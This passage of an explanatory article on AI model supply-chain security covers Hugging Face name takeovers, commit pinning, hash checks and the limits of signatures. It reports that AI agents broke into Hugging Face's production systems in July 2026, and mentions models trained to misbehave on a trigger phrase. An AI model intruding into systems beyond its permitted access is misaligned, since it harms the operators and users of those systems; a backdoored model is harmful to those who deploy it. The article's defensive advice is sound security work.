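An abandoned name is harder to notice if the publisher moved the model to a new account before deleting the old one. Hugging Face redirects requests for the old name, so applications keep working. Once a stranger registers the old name, the redirect stops and the same request fetches the stranger's model.

| | Account deleted | Model moved, then old account deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Before a stranger registers the name | request fails | request reaches the real model |
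| Afterwards, requesting by name | stranger's model | stranger's model |
| Afterwards, requesting a pinned commit | request fails | request fails |

The last row shows why Saraf and Balassiano recommend pinning a commit. A commit's identifier is a hash that depends on the repository's contents, so a stranger can't create a different model with the same identifier, and the company gets an outage instead of a malicious model. It can avoid the outage by keeping its own copy, which the researchers also advise for production systems.

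Saraf and Balassiano found that thousands of open-source projects refer to names an attacker could take over. They don't report that criminals had used any of these names, and some of the references may be in example code that nobody runs, but registering a name costs an attacker almost nothing.

### What a hash from Hugging Face would prove

A commit pin protects against someone who takes over an account, but it may not protect against an intruder at Hugging Face itself. If the operator's software requests a commit and accepts whatever arrives, the operator is relying on the site to send the right files. To avoid this, the software has to recompute the files' hashes and compare them with a record kept elsewhere.

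This became a practical question in July 2026, when AI agents from OpenAI broke into part of Hugging Face's production systems. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face reported that it had verified its own container images and software packages as clean. For public models it reported only "no evidence of tampering", which is a weaker assurance than a check of every file would give. The difference may reflect the far larger number of models, and nothing published suggests that the intruders altered any of them.

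According to Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, the intruders were in Hugging Face's systems from July 11 to 13. Checking a model downloaded that week against the hash on the site would not have ruled out tampering, because the file and the hash came from the same site. An operator who had recorded a model's hash before July 11 could download the model again and know whether it had changed. Everyone else had to rely on Hugging Face's assurance or, for the few models that had one, the publisher's signature.

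### When the publisher is the risk

A valid signature doesn't show that a model is safe. CoSAI says signing doesn't guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness. A publisher can train a model to misbehave when it sees a certain phrase and then sign it, and every check in the first table would pass. Google (2025) promises that users can trust a signed model, but assumes that nobody has compromised the infrastructure that trained it. A signature also doesn't cover the software that loads the model, so a server with vLLM's video flaw would be just as vulnerable with verified weights.

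Sceptics can therefore argue that integrity checks address the wrong problem, and the malicious models described earlier partly support this. The people who uploaded the password-stealing repository and the GGUF files with hidden trojans controlled the accounts they used, so they could have signed everything. LiteLLM's malicious October release had a genuine signature. A team that tries several new models a week from unfamiliar accounts gains much more from testing them on an isolated machine than from verifying signatures.

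The argument is weaker for models that a company has already chosen. In the GGUF campaign, the attacker added the dangerous chat template after publishing the files, so anyone checking against the earlier hashes would have rejected the new version. They would still have had the trojan on disk, but not the template meant to get someone to run it. Signatures can also expose impostors, such as the fake copies of Qwen2, if the real publisher signs its models and users require a signature. Few publishers sign their models at present, so a missing signature is rarely a reason for suspicion.

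Hashes also help after an attack. If a publisher announces that a version was malicious, a company that logs the hash of every model it loads can find the affected servers in minutes. For a self-hosted embedding model, checking the hashes at each load also ensures that its files match the pinned version.

Only a small part of this is useful to the heating company. When it copies an approved model to its own storage, it can verify the publisher's signature, if there is one, and save the manifest's hash with its deployment settings, where someone who breaks into the storage can't change it. The server then checks the files each time it loads them, which adds about a minute per start at 2 GB per second. The company still has to decide whether to trust the publisher.
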